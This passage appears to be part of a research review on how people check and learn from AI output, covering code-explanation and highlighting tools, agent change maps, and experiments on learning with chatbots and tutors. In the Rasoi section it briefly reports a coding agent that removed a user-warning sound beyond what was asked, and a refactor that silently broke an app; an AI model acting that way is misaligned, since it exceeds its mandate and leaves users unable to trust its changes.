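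Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. The tool was certainly unreliable on these questions, but a person who expects a chatbot to know about films may still have a sensible reason to accept its answer. The experiments establish that people didn't recognise wrong answers and that having those answers made them more confident. They don't show that people would do the same after learning how badly the AI performs on such questions. The researchers suggest testing whether teaching people how and when language models fail would make them more willing to say "I don't know".

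### Evidence and appeal

A feature of a chatbot's answer is evidence of correctness only if it tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Sources can meet this standard because they lead to information the model didn't write, and they have the best experimental support of these features. Contradictions can meet it too, though a wrong explanation may contain none. Written steps are useful when the reader can check them and knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Expressed doubt is useful only if the model expresses it more often when it is wrong.

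A wrong answer can have fluent prose, a confident tone and a display of thinking just as easily as a right one, so on their own these features mainly make an answer more appealing. Full reasoning traces are harder to classify. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment may have learned something from them, while participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment did worse with them, and neither experiment is strong enough to settle the question.

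## Tools that help programmers understand AI-written code

Code is easier to check than most AI output because a programmer can run it. If an AI writes a function that sorts a list, the programmer can give it a list and look at the result without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, programming should be one of the best places to look for a benefit. Most tools meant to help programmers understand AI-written code explain the code or show what happens when it runs. They reveal little about how the AI produced it.

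Running code only checks the inputs that someone tries, though. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that charges $5 for shipping but makes orders of $50 or more free, and the AI writes this:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    # Orders of $50 or more ship free
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The function gives the right fee for orders of $20 and $80. For an order of exactly $50 it charges $5, because the third line uses ">" (more than) instead of ">=" (at least). The comment above that line states the rule correctly, so a programmer who reads the comment and tries two ordinary orders will find nothing wrong.

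### Code that passes its tests but is not secure

Some flaws don't show up in ordinary tests. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had 47 people, mostly students, complete five security-related programming tasks. Everyone could search the web, and 33 of them could also use an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The other 14 worked without it.

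| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant were less likely than people without it to write secure answers on four of the five tasks, but on average they rated their answers as more secure on all five. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure answers tended to trust it more. On the file task, their average trust was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who wrote secure answers, although the percentages imply that only four people with the assistant did so.

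One participant asked the assistant for a function to sign messages and got one that was missing a line. After an error message revealed this, the participant fixed it, wrote some tests and submitted the code when it passed them, but the code was still insecure. Tests that only check whether the function signs a message can't reveal this kind of flaw.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison group had 14 people, so each person accounts for seven percentage points of its results. After Perry and colleagues accounted for experience and the number of statistical tests, the assistant's effect was not statistically significant on any single task and narrowly missed significance for all five together (p = .056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant introduced only 10% more security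 bugs than those without one. Perry and colleagues also used Codex, which is far behind current models. Their experiment is more useful as a warning that people may feel surer of code because an AI wrote it, and that passing tests can strengthen that feeling.

### Labels beside the code

A programmer who doesn't understand a suggestion can ask a chatbot to explain it. *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) covers 31 studies of AI tools that explain code. It found that the explanations were often inaccurate or unclear and that novices had trouble asking for what they needed. It also describes four ways researchers measure how well people understand code: asking for facts about it, asking for a judgement such as a better name for a function, asking how confident people feel, and having them edit or repair it.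 Only repairing code comes close to measuring whether people catch errors.

Yan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested Ivie, a tool that explains code without being asked. When the programming assistant GitHub Copilot suggests code, Ivie sends it to a language model, which splits it into parts and describes each in a few words. For a single-line suggestion, the labels appear directly below the parts they describe. For longer suggestions, notes in the right margin summarise each block, and the programmer can point at a line to see its details. The labels disappear when the programmer accepts the code or clicks elsewhere, and a button brings them back.

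The researchers compared Ivie with an in-editor chatbot that could explain selected code. Both used GPT-3.5. The 32 participants, nearly all master's or doctoral students, used each tool for one five-minute task, such as blurring a picture by the right amount, with an unfamiliar image-processing command. They then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the command and its settings.

After using Ivie, people answered 90.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.0% after using the chatbot. Guessing would give 50%, so people had learned fairly little with the chatbot. They also answered faster after using Ivie (2.8 seconds per question instead of 3.6) and found the task less demanding. Four people using the chatbot ended a task with code that didn't run properly, and nobody using Ivie did.

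The chatbot had offered much the same information. In a sample of sessions the researchers checked, the correct answers matched the chatbot's descriptions word for word about as often as they matched Ivie's. But the chatbot's descriptions were part of much longer texts, and people had to ask for them. Ivie's advantage probably came from putting a short description where people were already looking. This fits the cost-benefit theory, in which people use an explanation when it takes little effort.

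The experiment didn't test whether people would notice wrong code. The researchers chose tasks for which Copilot almost always suggested a suitable command, then asked people what the command did. People answered soon after the task, so the scores don't measure what they would remember later, a question closer to Shen and Tamkin's trial of learning with AI. The labels can also be wrong. In a check of 100 explanations of two commands from the study, 97 were correct, but explanations of less common or more complicated code might contain more mistakes.

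For the shipping function, a label below `total > 50` might read "checks whether the total is greater than 50." A programmer who compared this with the original request could notice the missing case. A label that read "checks whether the order qualifies for free shipping" would repeat the code's intended purpose and hide the error.

### Highlighting code that may be wrong

Labels describe everything, so the programmer still has to decide where to look closely. An editor can instead highlight the places where an error seems most likely. A language model generates code in small pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols, and it gives each possible token a probability. One way to find likely errors is to look for tokens with a low probability. But a low probability doesn't necessarily indicate a mistake. When the model names a variable, for example, each possible name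 may have a low probability because there are many good ones.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. To identify these tokens, the researchers had other programmers correct the same code, then highlighted every token that at least four out of six people had edited.

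In the main experiment, 30 employees of a technology company each corrected three pieces of faulty code, one with each type of highlighting and one with none. They had up to ten minutes per piece.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
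| Highlighted tokens changed or removed | – | 26% | 65% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit over no highlights. People were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted, but the difference between highlighting likely edits and no highlights was less certain (p = .066). The differences in test results could be due to chance. Many people ran out of time, which makes both speed and test results harder to interpret.

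People changed 26% of the low-probability tokens when these were highlighted and 23% of the same tokens when they weren't, so they didn't simply change whatever the screen highlighted. Highlighting the tokens likely to need editing raised the share changed from about 47% to 65%. Participants still rated these highlights as neutral in usefulness, and some said they didn't know whether to delete the marked code, replace it or add something.

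One task also shows how a good highlight can mislead. The code was supposed to convert numbers to base 7 but added an unnecessary zero to every result. The edit-based method highlighted only that zero. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted code with that error, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those with the edit-based highlight submitted it soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average. The groups are too small to show that the highlight made people careless, but it didn't point them to the remaining error.

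These results are close to a best case for edit-based highlighting, because the researchers already knew how other people had corrected the same code. An everyday tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of programmers' past edits, but they did not test one.

In the shipping function, a tool that highlights low-probability tokens might mark the ">", since the tool in the experiment often marked comparison symbols. But it often marked correct ones, so the programmer would have little reason to take the mark seriously. An edit-based tool would mark the ">" only if it had learned that programmers tend to correct such conditions.

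### Showing values while the code runs

Live programming editors make it easier to check code by running it continuously and showing the values of variables beside each line. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that combines this with an AI assistant that offers several suggestions. When the programmer previews a suggestion, boxes next to the code show the values of its variables at every step and update after each edit.

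The study had 17 participants, mostly students. Eight had these boxes, while the other nine could run the code with a button and add commands to print values. In two ten-minute tasks, everyone chose from the same five AI suggestions.

The first task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the suggestions was fully correct. Three people without the boxes submitted code that mishandled ties. One of them had relied partly on a comment that wrongly described the code as resolving ties alphabetically. All eight people with the boxes found the problem, five of them by noticing that two pairs had the same count.

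In the second task, calculating statistics from a table about dogs, two of the five suggestions were correct. Three people without the boxes ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were correct, while nobody with the boxes did. One of the three said they had forgotten which suggestions looked promising after changing and rerunning each one.

All six failures occurred without live programming, but the difference was not statistically significant in either task (p = .206 for each). Across both tasks, five of the nine people without live programming failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. A test of that difference gives a p-value of about .03, but the researchers didn't plan this comparison, and it combines accepting wrong code with running out of time. The result is promising, and a larger experiment could easily confirm or overturn it.

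The boxes reduced the mental demand of the table task but not of the letter task. Ferdowsi and colleagues suggest that people with the boxes spent more of the letter task trying to fix the error, and the boxes did little to help them fix it. Some ran out of time and knew they had failed, while people who had missed the error could feel they had succeeded. A survey of how well people thought they had done would therefore have underrated the tool.

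The example text in the letter task contained a tie, so the values on the screen could reveal the error. In the shipping function, however, a box showing a fee of $0 for an $80 order would look correct. With live programming, the programmer can quickly change 80 to 50 and see the wrong fee, but only if they think to try 50. Ferdowsi and colleagues propose having an AI generate such test cases, which would help if the cases included the boundary.

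### Explaining a code review

In many software projects, someone other than the author reviews a change before it is added to the program. AI systems now do some of this reviewing, and a person then decides whether to follow their advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues asked 34 people to decide whether to accept nine real changes to Python code. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one.

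Each participant saw three changes with only the recommendation and three with review comments as well. For the other three, the screen also highlighted parts of the code that had led to the comments, and participants could point at the highlighted code to read a longer explanation.

| | Recommendation only | With review comments | With comments and explanations in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
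| Agreement with the AI | 66.7% | 89.2% | 77.5% |
| Average time per change (seconds) | 164 | 148 | 166 |

People trusted the AI most when they had the fullest explanations but followed it most often with only the comments. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations led people to examine the AI's advice more critically, and that the resulting disagreement may reflect better-calibrated trust.

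The results don't support that second suggestion. The AI's recommendation always matched what the software project had actually decided, so by the study's standard everyone who disagreed was wrong. If the detailed explanations did make people more critical, that only led them to reject more good advice. More scrutiny could still help when some of the advice is bad, and Gao and colleagues recommend testing this.

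The difference between 89.2% and 77.5% was also not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. A programming error made some code changes appear more often with one display than with another, so part of the difference may come from the changes themselves. Length may also have mattered, since the comments averaged 320 words and the additional explanations another 473, for changes of fewer than 55 lines.

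### When an agent changes many files

All of these experiments used short pieces of code. A coding agent can change many files after a single request, and the programmer then has to work out what it changed, whether it went beyond the request and how the new code fits with the old. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on code written by people. The AI-written changes may have been worse, larger or harder to follow, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

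The usual display is a diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. *VibeJam* (2026), a platform for studying how people build websites with agents, combines diffs with buttons for accepting or rejecting the changes. Users can preview the site or run tests before deciding. But a long list of changed lines can be hard to relate to the program as a whole, and several newer tools draw a map of the program instead.

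*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a map that shows which parts of a program an agent has added, changed or removed, and how these parts connect. The user can start with an overview and move to more detailed levels. Twelve people who regularly used coding agents tried it for a week on their own projects.

Some developers found real problems. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust, and the map showed that the agent had also removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to divide a web app into separate modules. The developer became suspicious when the map showed no new modules, and the app turned out to be broken.

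At the end of the week, ten of the twelve participants said Rasoi had made them more confident in their own understanding, but only two said it had increased their trust in the agent. That seems a sensible combination for a checking tool. However, Sahni and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't test whether the participants understood their programs better. Perry and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful about treating confidence as evidence of understanding.

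*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) did test understanding, in a small randomised experiment. Sixteen developers used a coding agent to add features to an existing program. Half had only a chat window. The others also had a graph of the program's main functions, which a language model generated and updated after each change. The graph marked the parts that the agent was working on or had just changed. Everyone completed three tasks of up to 15 minutes, each of which built on the previous one, and then answered questions about the program.

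| Median | Graph and chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had added (0 to 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Understanding of how parts are related (0 to 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Knowledge of exact places in the code (0 to 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on later tasks compared with the first (minutes) | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The clearest difference was that people with only the chat slowed down as the program grew, while people with the graph kept roughly the same pace. The graph group also seemed to know more about how the program's parts were related and less about where to find them in the code, but with eight people per group, both of these differences could be due to chance. Participants could look at their screens during the test, so the graph group may have read some of the relationships from the graph.

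Every participant's code passed all the tests, yet both groups scored below 40% on questions about the features they had just added. All eight people with the graph admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. Chou and colleagues point out that the tests were already written and participants could see them pass, which made it easy to leave the work to the agent. Tests can thus replace understanding as long as they cover everything that matters.

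Either map could show that the agent had changed the shipping part of the program, but neither would reveal the error in the shipping function, because each map would look the same with ">" as with ">=".

Other ideas are still proposals. Sahni and colleagues suggest letting experts add notes to a map to explain why the program works as it does. This would add to the program's provenance, the record of where each part came from and why it is there. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for experiments that compare notes in the code with chat windows, and that compare automatic warnings with explanations on request. It also recommends measuring whether reviewers check the AI's output, which few existing studies have done.

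A tool can also involve the programmer before the agent writes any code. Some professional developers already ask agents for a written plan, but important decisions are easy to miss in a long document. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that asks yes-or-no questions about the design. For a website that manages conference submissions, it might ask whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their work. Aporia keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit and turns each one into tests for the finished code.

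Fourteen programmers added features to an existing program with Aporia and with an ordinary planning agent. Their idea of what the code did matched the actual code more closely when they used Aporia. This match measures understanding more directly than a confidence rating does, but the group was small.

For the shipping function, Aporia could ask whether an order of exactly $50 should ship free. If the programmer answered yes, a test for that amount would fail if the agent wrote ">". This works only if Aporia asks the question or the programmer adds the decision to the list. Aporia generates both the tests and the code, so if it misinterprets an answer the same way in both, the wrong code will pass.

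## What people learn while an AI helps them

Labels, highlights and live values help only programmers who know enough to use them. A programmer who reads that the shipping function tests for "greater than 50" still has to realise that the test is wrong. People who don't understand a task can't judge advice about it, and they usually learn to understand it by doing it. If an AI does the task for them, they may never learn enough to check its work.

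In the earlier made-up example, the AI was 80% accurate, and a user who caught 60% of its errors raised accuracy by eight percentage points. If the user knew less about the work and caught only 20% of the errors, checking would not improve accuracy, because the user would spoil as many answers as they corrected.

Researchers study what people learn while an AI helps them by taking the AI away and testing what they can do alone. Some experiments found that AI help reduced learning, while others found an increase. Much of the difference seems to depend on what the AI did for the learner and what the comparison group did instead.

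### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. They had up to 35 minutes, written instructions and access to web search. Half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

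Developers who used the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, while those who worked without it scored about 67% (p = .010). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant didn't save a measurable amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. However, everyone with AI finished the second task in time, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

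Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The median developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. The gap in quiz scores was largest for questions about finding errors, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. If this result holds up, it matters for reliance because people need to be able to find errors when they supervise AI-written code.

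The researchers also watched recordings of how people used the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
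| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. This is weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning, because the highest score in the table comes from two people and participants chose how to use the assistant. A developer who already understood this kind of programming would find it easier to ask good conceptual questions, and would probably have done better on the quiz anyway.

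People who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it but did about as well on the quiz. This suggests that extra effort alone isn't enough for people to learn more, though the groups were small and self-selected.

Coding agents leave the programmer with even less to do than a chat assistant does. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot. Those who used an agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. Developers in Chou and colleagues' experiment also scored low when tested on features that an agent had just added for them.

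### A short session with a chatbot

Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new, while Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied skills that most adults already have to some degree. In three experiments, 1,222 people recruited online solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts. Some had a chat assistant based on GPT-5 for most of the session. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solution to each problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three final problems to do alone.

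| Final three problems | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after working with AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, after working without AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after working with AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, after working without AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it, so the AI group may have kept more people who were bad at fractions.

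In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = .019), while the difference in skipping no longer was. The reading experiment then found a gap of 13 points and a clear difference in skipping.

In each experiment, about half of the gap comes from extra skipped problems and the rest from extra wrong answers. So some people stopped trying, and forgetting how to do fractions doesn't explain the whole gap. Giving up is an especially plausible explanation in the reading experiment, because five practice questions are unlikely to teach an adult much about reading. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow by comparison, but they did not test this explanation.

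Participants also lost nothing by giving up, since they received a flat payment and the instructions said there was no penalty for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues tested them within minutes of removing the AI, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with daily use.

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

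| Reported use of the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had the AI, while people who asked for answers did worse. The three AI groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, which makes the comparison somewhat more convincing, but that test had only three easy questions. People who ignored the AI (third row) practised alone, just like the comparison group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems, most likely because they were more able or more determined to begin with. The same kind of difference could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

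### A chatbot and a tutor in school maths

Researchers can study hints more fairly if they, rather than the learners, decide what the AI will give. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without help. The exam problems closely resembled the practice problems.

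The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second group also had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. A third group had a tutor based on the same model, which was instructed to give hints in steps without revealing the answer. The tutor was also given correct solutions to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

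| Average score | Notes and textbook | Plain chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The plain chatbot improved practice scores by almost half but lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did about as well on the exam as students who used a textbook. The estimate is precise enough to make an exam gain of more than about two percentage points unlikely.

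Bastani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot harmed learning mainly because students used it as a crutch, rather than because it taught them wrong methods. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do measurably worse on an exam problem when the chatbot's reasoning tended to be wrong on the matching practice problem. There was weaker evidence that its arithmetic errors did some harm. If the researchers are right, a more accurate model would not solve the problem, and students might be even more tempted to rely on it.

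The chatbot's errors did matter during practice, when students scored much lower on the problems it tended to get wrong. Students needed to understand the maths to notice the errors, but they were using the chatbot because they didn't understand that maths yet.

Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they hadn't. A school that judged the tools by practice scores or student opinion would have approved both.

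A more recent experiment found a similar pattern, but no harm. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) randomly assigned students in a course on mathematical proofs to get AI support earlier or later. Earlier access raised their homework scores while they had the AI, but gave them no measurable advantage on an exam without it. One student said the support reassured them about finished solutions but didn't give them much confidence with new problems.

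### Trials in which AI tutoring helped

The largest positive trial included 7,200 students in 55 ordinary university classes on applied subjects such as statistics, machine learning and logistics (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using AI immediately and which would wait a term.

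Instructors designed their own tools with technical support from the researchers. Many built coaches that answered questions with further questions, or tutors that set practice problems and gave feedback. Some built simulations or had students interview characters played by an AI.

Li and colleagues measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. They compared each class with the same course in earlier terms, then compared the changes between the two groups. AI raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.59), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 63% of it. Attendance, participation and course ratings did not change measurably.

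This is strong evidence that AI can help people learn, because the trial lasted whole terms and used real exams. The size of the benefit is less certain, since the researchers randomised only a few dozen classes rather than individual students. Instructors also knew which group they were in, and those who had just designed a new tool may have put more thought into the rest of their teaching.

Li and colleagues say that their result contradicts earlier negative findings, and they credit the freedom they gave instructors to design their own tools. But the trial had no group with a standard tool, so it can't show that instructors' designs work better than a standard one. The conflict with Bastani and colleagues is also smaller than it sounds, because the harm in Turkey came from a plain chatbot, whereas most of the university instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their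 reasoning before they got an answer. This was sometimes hard to enforce, and one instructor changed the prompt several times but found that the AI "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) found a benefit even with general-purpose models and simple instructions. Their 2,383 participants took a practice test for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. Both kinds of tutor knew which questions the student had got wrong. Afterwards, everyone took a second test with new questions and no help.

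Scores rose by 6.15 percentage points more with AI tutoring than with the videos (4.08 to 8.21), or roughly two more correct answers out of 27. Students gained about as much from AI tutors as from human tutors, and the difference was small enough to meet the researchers' standard for equivalence. The results also met that standard on the mathematical questions alone, but not on the verbal questions, where students with human tutors averaged slightly higher. The company Handshake AI ran the study.

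The comparison group in the trial watched unrelated videos, so the trial shows that an hour with an AI tutor is better than an hour without studying, but not that it is better than an hour of practising alone. In the experiments by Shen and Tamkin, Liu and colleagues, and Bastani and colleagues, the comparison groups worked on the same problems themselves. An AI could easily teach people something and still teach them less than they would learn from practising alone.

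A smaller trial made a more demanding comparison, between an AI and human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who studied maths with a language model trained for teaching did at least as well on every measure as pupils who chatted with human tutors. However, human tutors checked each of the model's messages before pupils saw it. They approved 76% with at most one or two characters changed and could rewrite the others, so the result applies to an AI under close supervision. The team also developed the model it tested.

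The choice of practice problems may matter as much as the conversation about them. In an interview in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung describe students who all had the same AI tutor. Those who also had a personalised sequence of questions did about 0.15 standard deviations better on the final exam than those who didn't. If changing the questions alone makes this much difference, the conversations can't be the whole reason AI tutoring helps.

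### Wrong reasons for right answers

An AI that gives correct answers may still teach people something false if its explanations are wrong. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what happens after people receive such explanations. They asked 160 people to sort photographs of buildings by architectural style (Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian).

Everyone classified six buildings by style alone, then 12 more with or without an AI's help, then another six alone. The AI's advice was always right. One group saw only the advice, another also saw a correct explanation, and a third saw an explanation that described features of the wrong style. At the end, people described each style in their own words, and a language model graded their descriptions.

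| | No AI | Advice only | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy alone afterwards | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Change from first test (percentage points) | −2.9 | +13.8 | +13.7 | +11.2 |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

The results don't establish the abstract's claim that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own. People who had seen wrong explanations did nine percentage points worse afterwards than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .085). Most of the gap already existed before the explanations appeared, since the two groups' improvements differed by only 2.5 points.

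There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected people's descriptions of the styles. People who saw wrong explanations gave significantly worse descriptions than those who saw only the advice (p = .046). They may have picked up false ideas about what makes a building Art Deco while still getting better at recognising one. This could cause problems later, for example if they had to teach someone else or justify a decision.

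The paper gives too little attention to two other results. All three groups with AI improved, while the group without it did not. The AI was always right, so its advice worked like an answer key, which the group without AI lacked. Correct explanations added nothing to this improvement. People who saw them improved by 13.7 points, compared with 13.8 for people who saw only the answers.

### Hints, explaining back and trying first

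Teachers and designers often recommend that an AI give hints instead of answers, make learners explain things back, or wait until they have tried the problem themselves. These ideas are sensible, but few experiments have tested them separately.

The evidence that AI help improves learning is strongest for hints, at least compared with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to work on algebra and statistics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. People learned significantly more with ChatGPT's help than with none, and their gains did not differ measurably from those of people who got the tutors' help.

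It's less clear that hints teach more than full answers do. The Turkish trial comes closest to testing this, but its tutor also had correct solutions and teachers' notes that the plain chatbot lacked. A cleaner experiment would give both versions the same information and vary only whether they reveal the answer. Some evidence of this kind comes from three experiments by Gajos and colleagues on decisions about food. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people in those experiments learned more when an AI gave them an explanation without a recommendation, because they had to reach the conclusion themselves.

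Kazemitabaar and colleagues had earlier built CodeAid, a programming assistant for students that withholds finished code. It outlines the solution in plain language, or marks the faulty lines in a student's program and suggests how to fix them. But students can easily get finished code from other tools, so the researchers looked for ways to make students think about AI-written code.

Researchers designed seven techniques to make students work through AI-generated code. In one, called Lead-and-Reveal, the AI asks what the next step should be and shows each line of code only after the student has answered. In another, Trace-and-Predict, students see the code and predict the values of its variables as it runs. Other techniques had students put scrambled lines in order, find planted errors or retype the code.

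In the first study, 82 students practised with one of these techniques or with ordinary AI-written code and an explanation, then solved similar problems without AI. In the second, 42 students tried improved versions of the two most promising techniques, as well as ordinary code.

| | Ordinary code and explanation | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study: score without AI (out of 100) | 31.5 | 58.3 | 54.1 |
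| Second study: score without AI (out of 100) | 57.6 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| Second study: time on main practice task (minutes) | 7.8 | 14.3 | 20.9 |

Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from any of the techniques, although the abstract calls Lead-and-Reveal the most effective. In the first study, Lead-and-Reveal did much better than ordinary code (p = .058), but each group had only 10 or 11 students. In the second, it had the lowest average of the three.

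The second study may have been a harder comparison for the other techniques because the ordinary code now came with an explanation of each line, an idea taken from Ivie, the tool that labels code in the editor. If such explanations help students learn, the other techniques had less room to do better. The students' tests also differed. They wrote whole programs in the first study and filled in missing lines in the second.

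Lead-and-Reveal may have helped students judge their own ability. Their confidence had a weak but statistically significant correlation with their later scores (r = .26), while the correlations for the other two were lower and not significant (.16 and .15). The differences between these correlations are small, and the researchers did not report testing them.

Somewhat better evidence supports giving students scrambled code. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that Hou and colleagues tested CodeTailor, which answers a request for help with lines of code that the student has to put in order. Students learned more this way than when they received the finished code. Ordering the lines makes students work out how a program fits together, while retyping the program does not.

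None of these trials isolates the effect of trying first. Most instructors in the university trial required it, but they combined it with explanations, feedback and extra practice. Li and colleagues say the trial was too small to separate the effects of different designs. In the experiments on advice, deciding first did little to protect people from an AI's mistakes. Trying first might do more for learning, since students who have just failed at a problem know which part of the answer to look for.

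## Observation and surveys of AI use at work and in study

At work and in study, people make many of the choices that researchers make for them in experiments, such as which task to do, which tool to use and what to learn about it, often over weeks or months. Studies of this ordinary use can reveal habits that a single session would miss. But people who understand a tool or a task well also differ from others in experience, motivation and the kind of work they do, any of which could explain why they use AI differently.

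### Professionals with a data-science agent

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud as they worked with a coding agent. There were five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task taken from a real hiring test.

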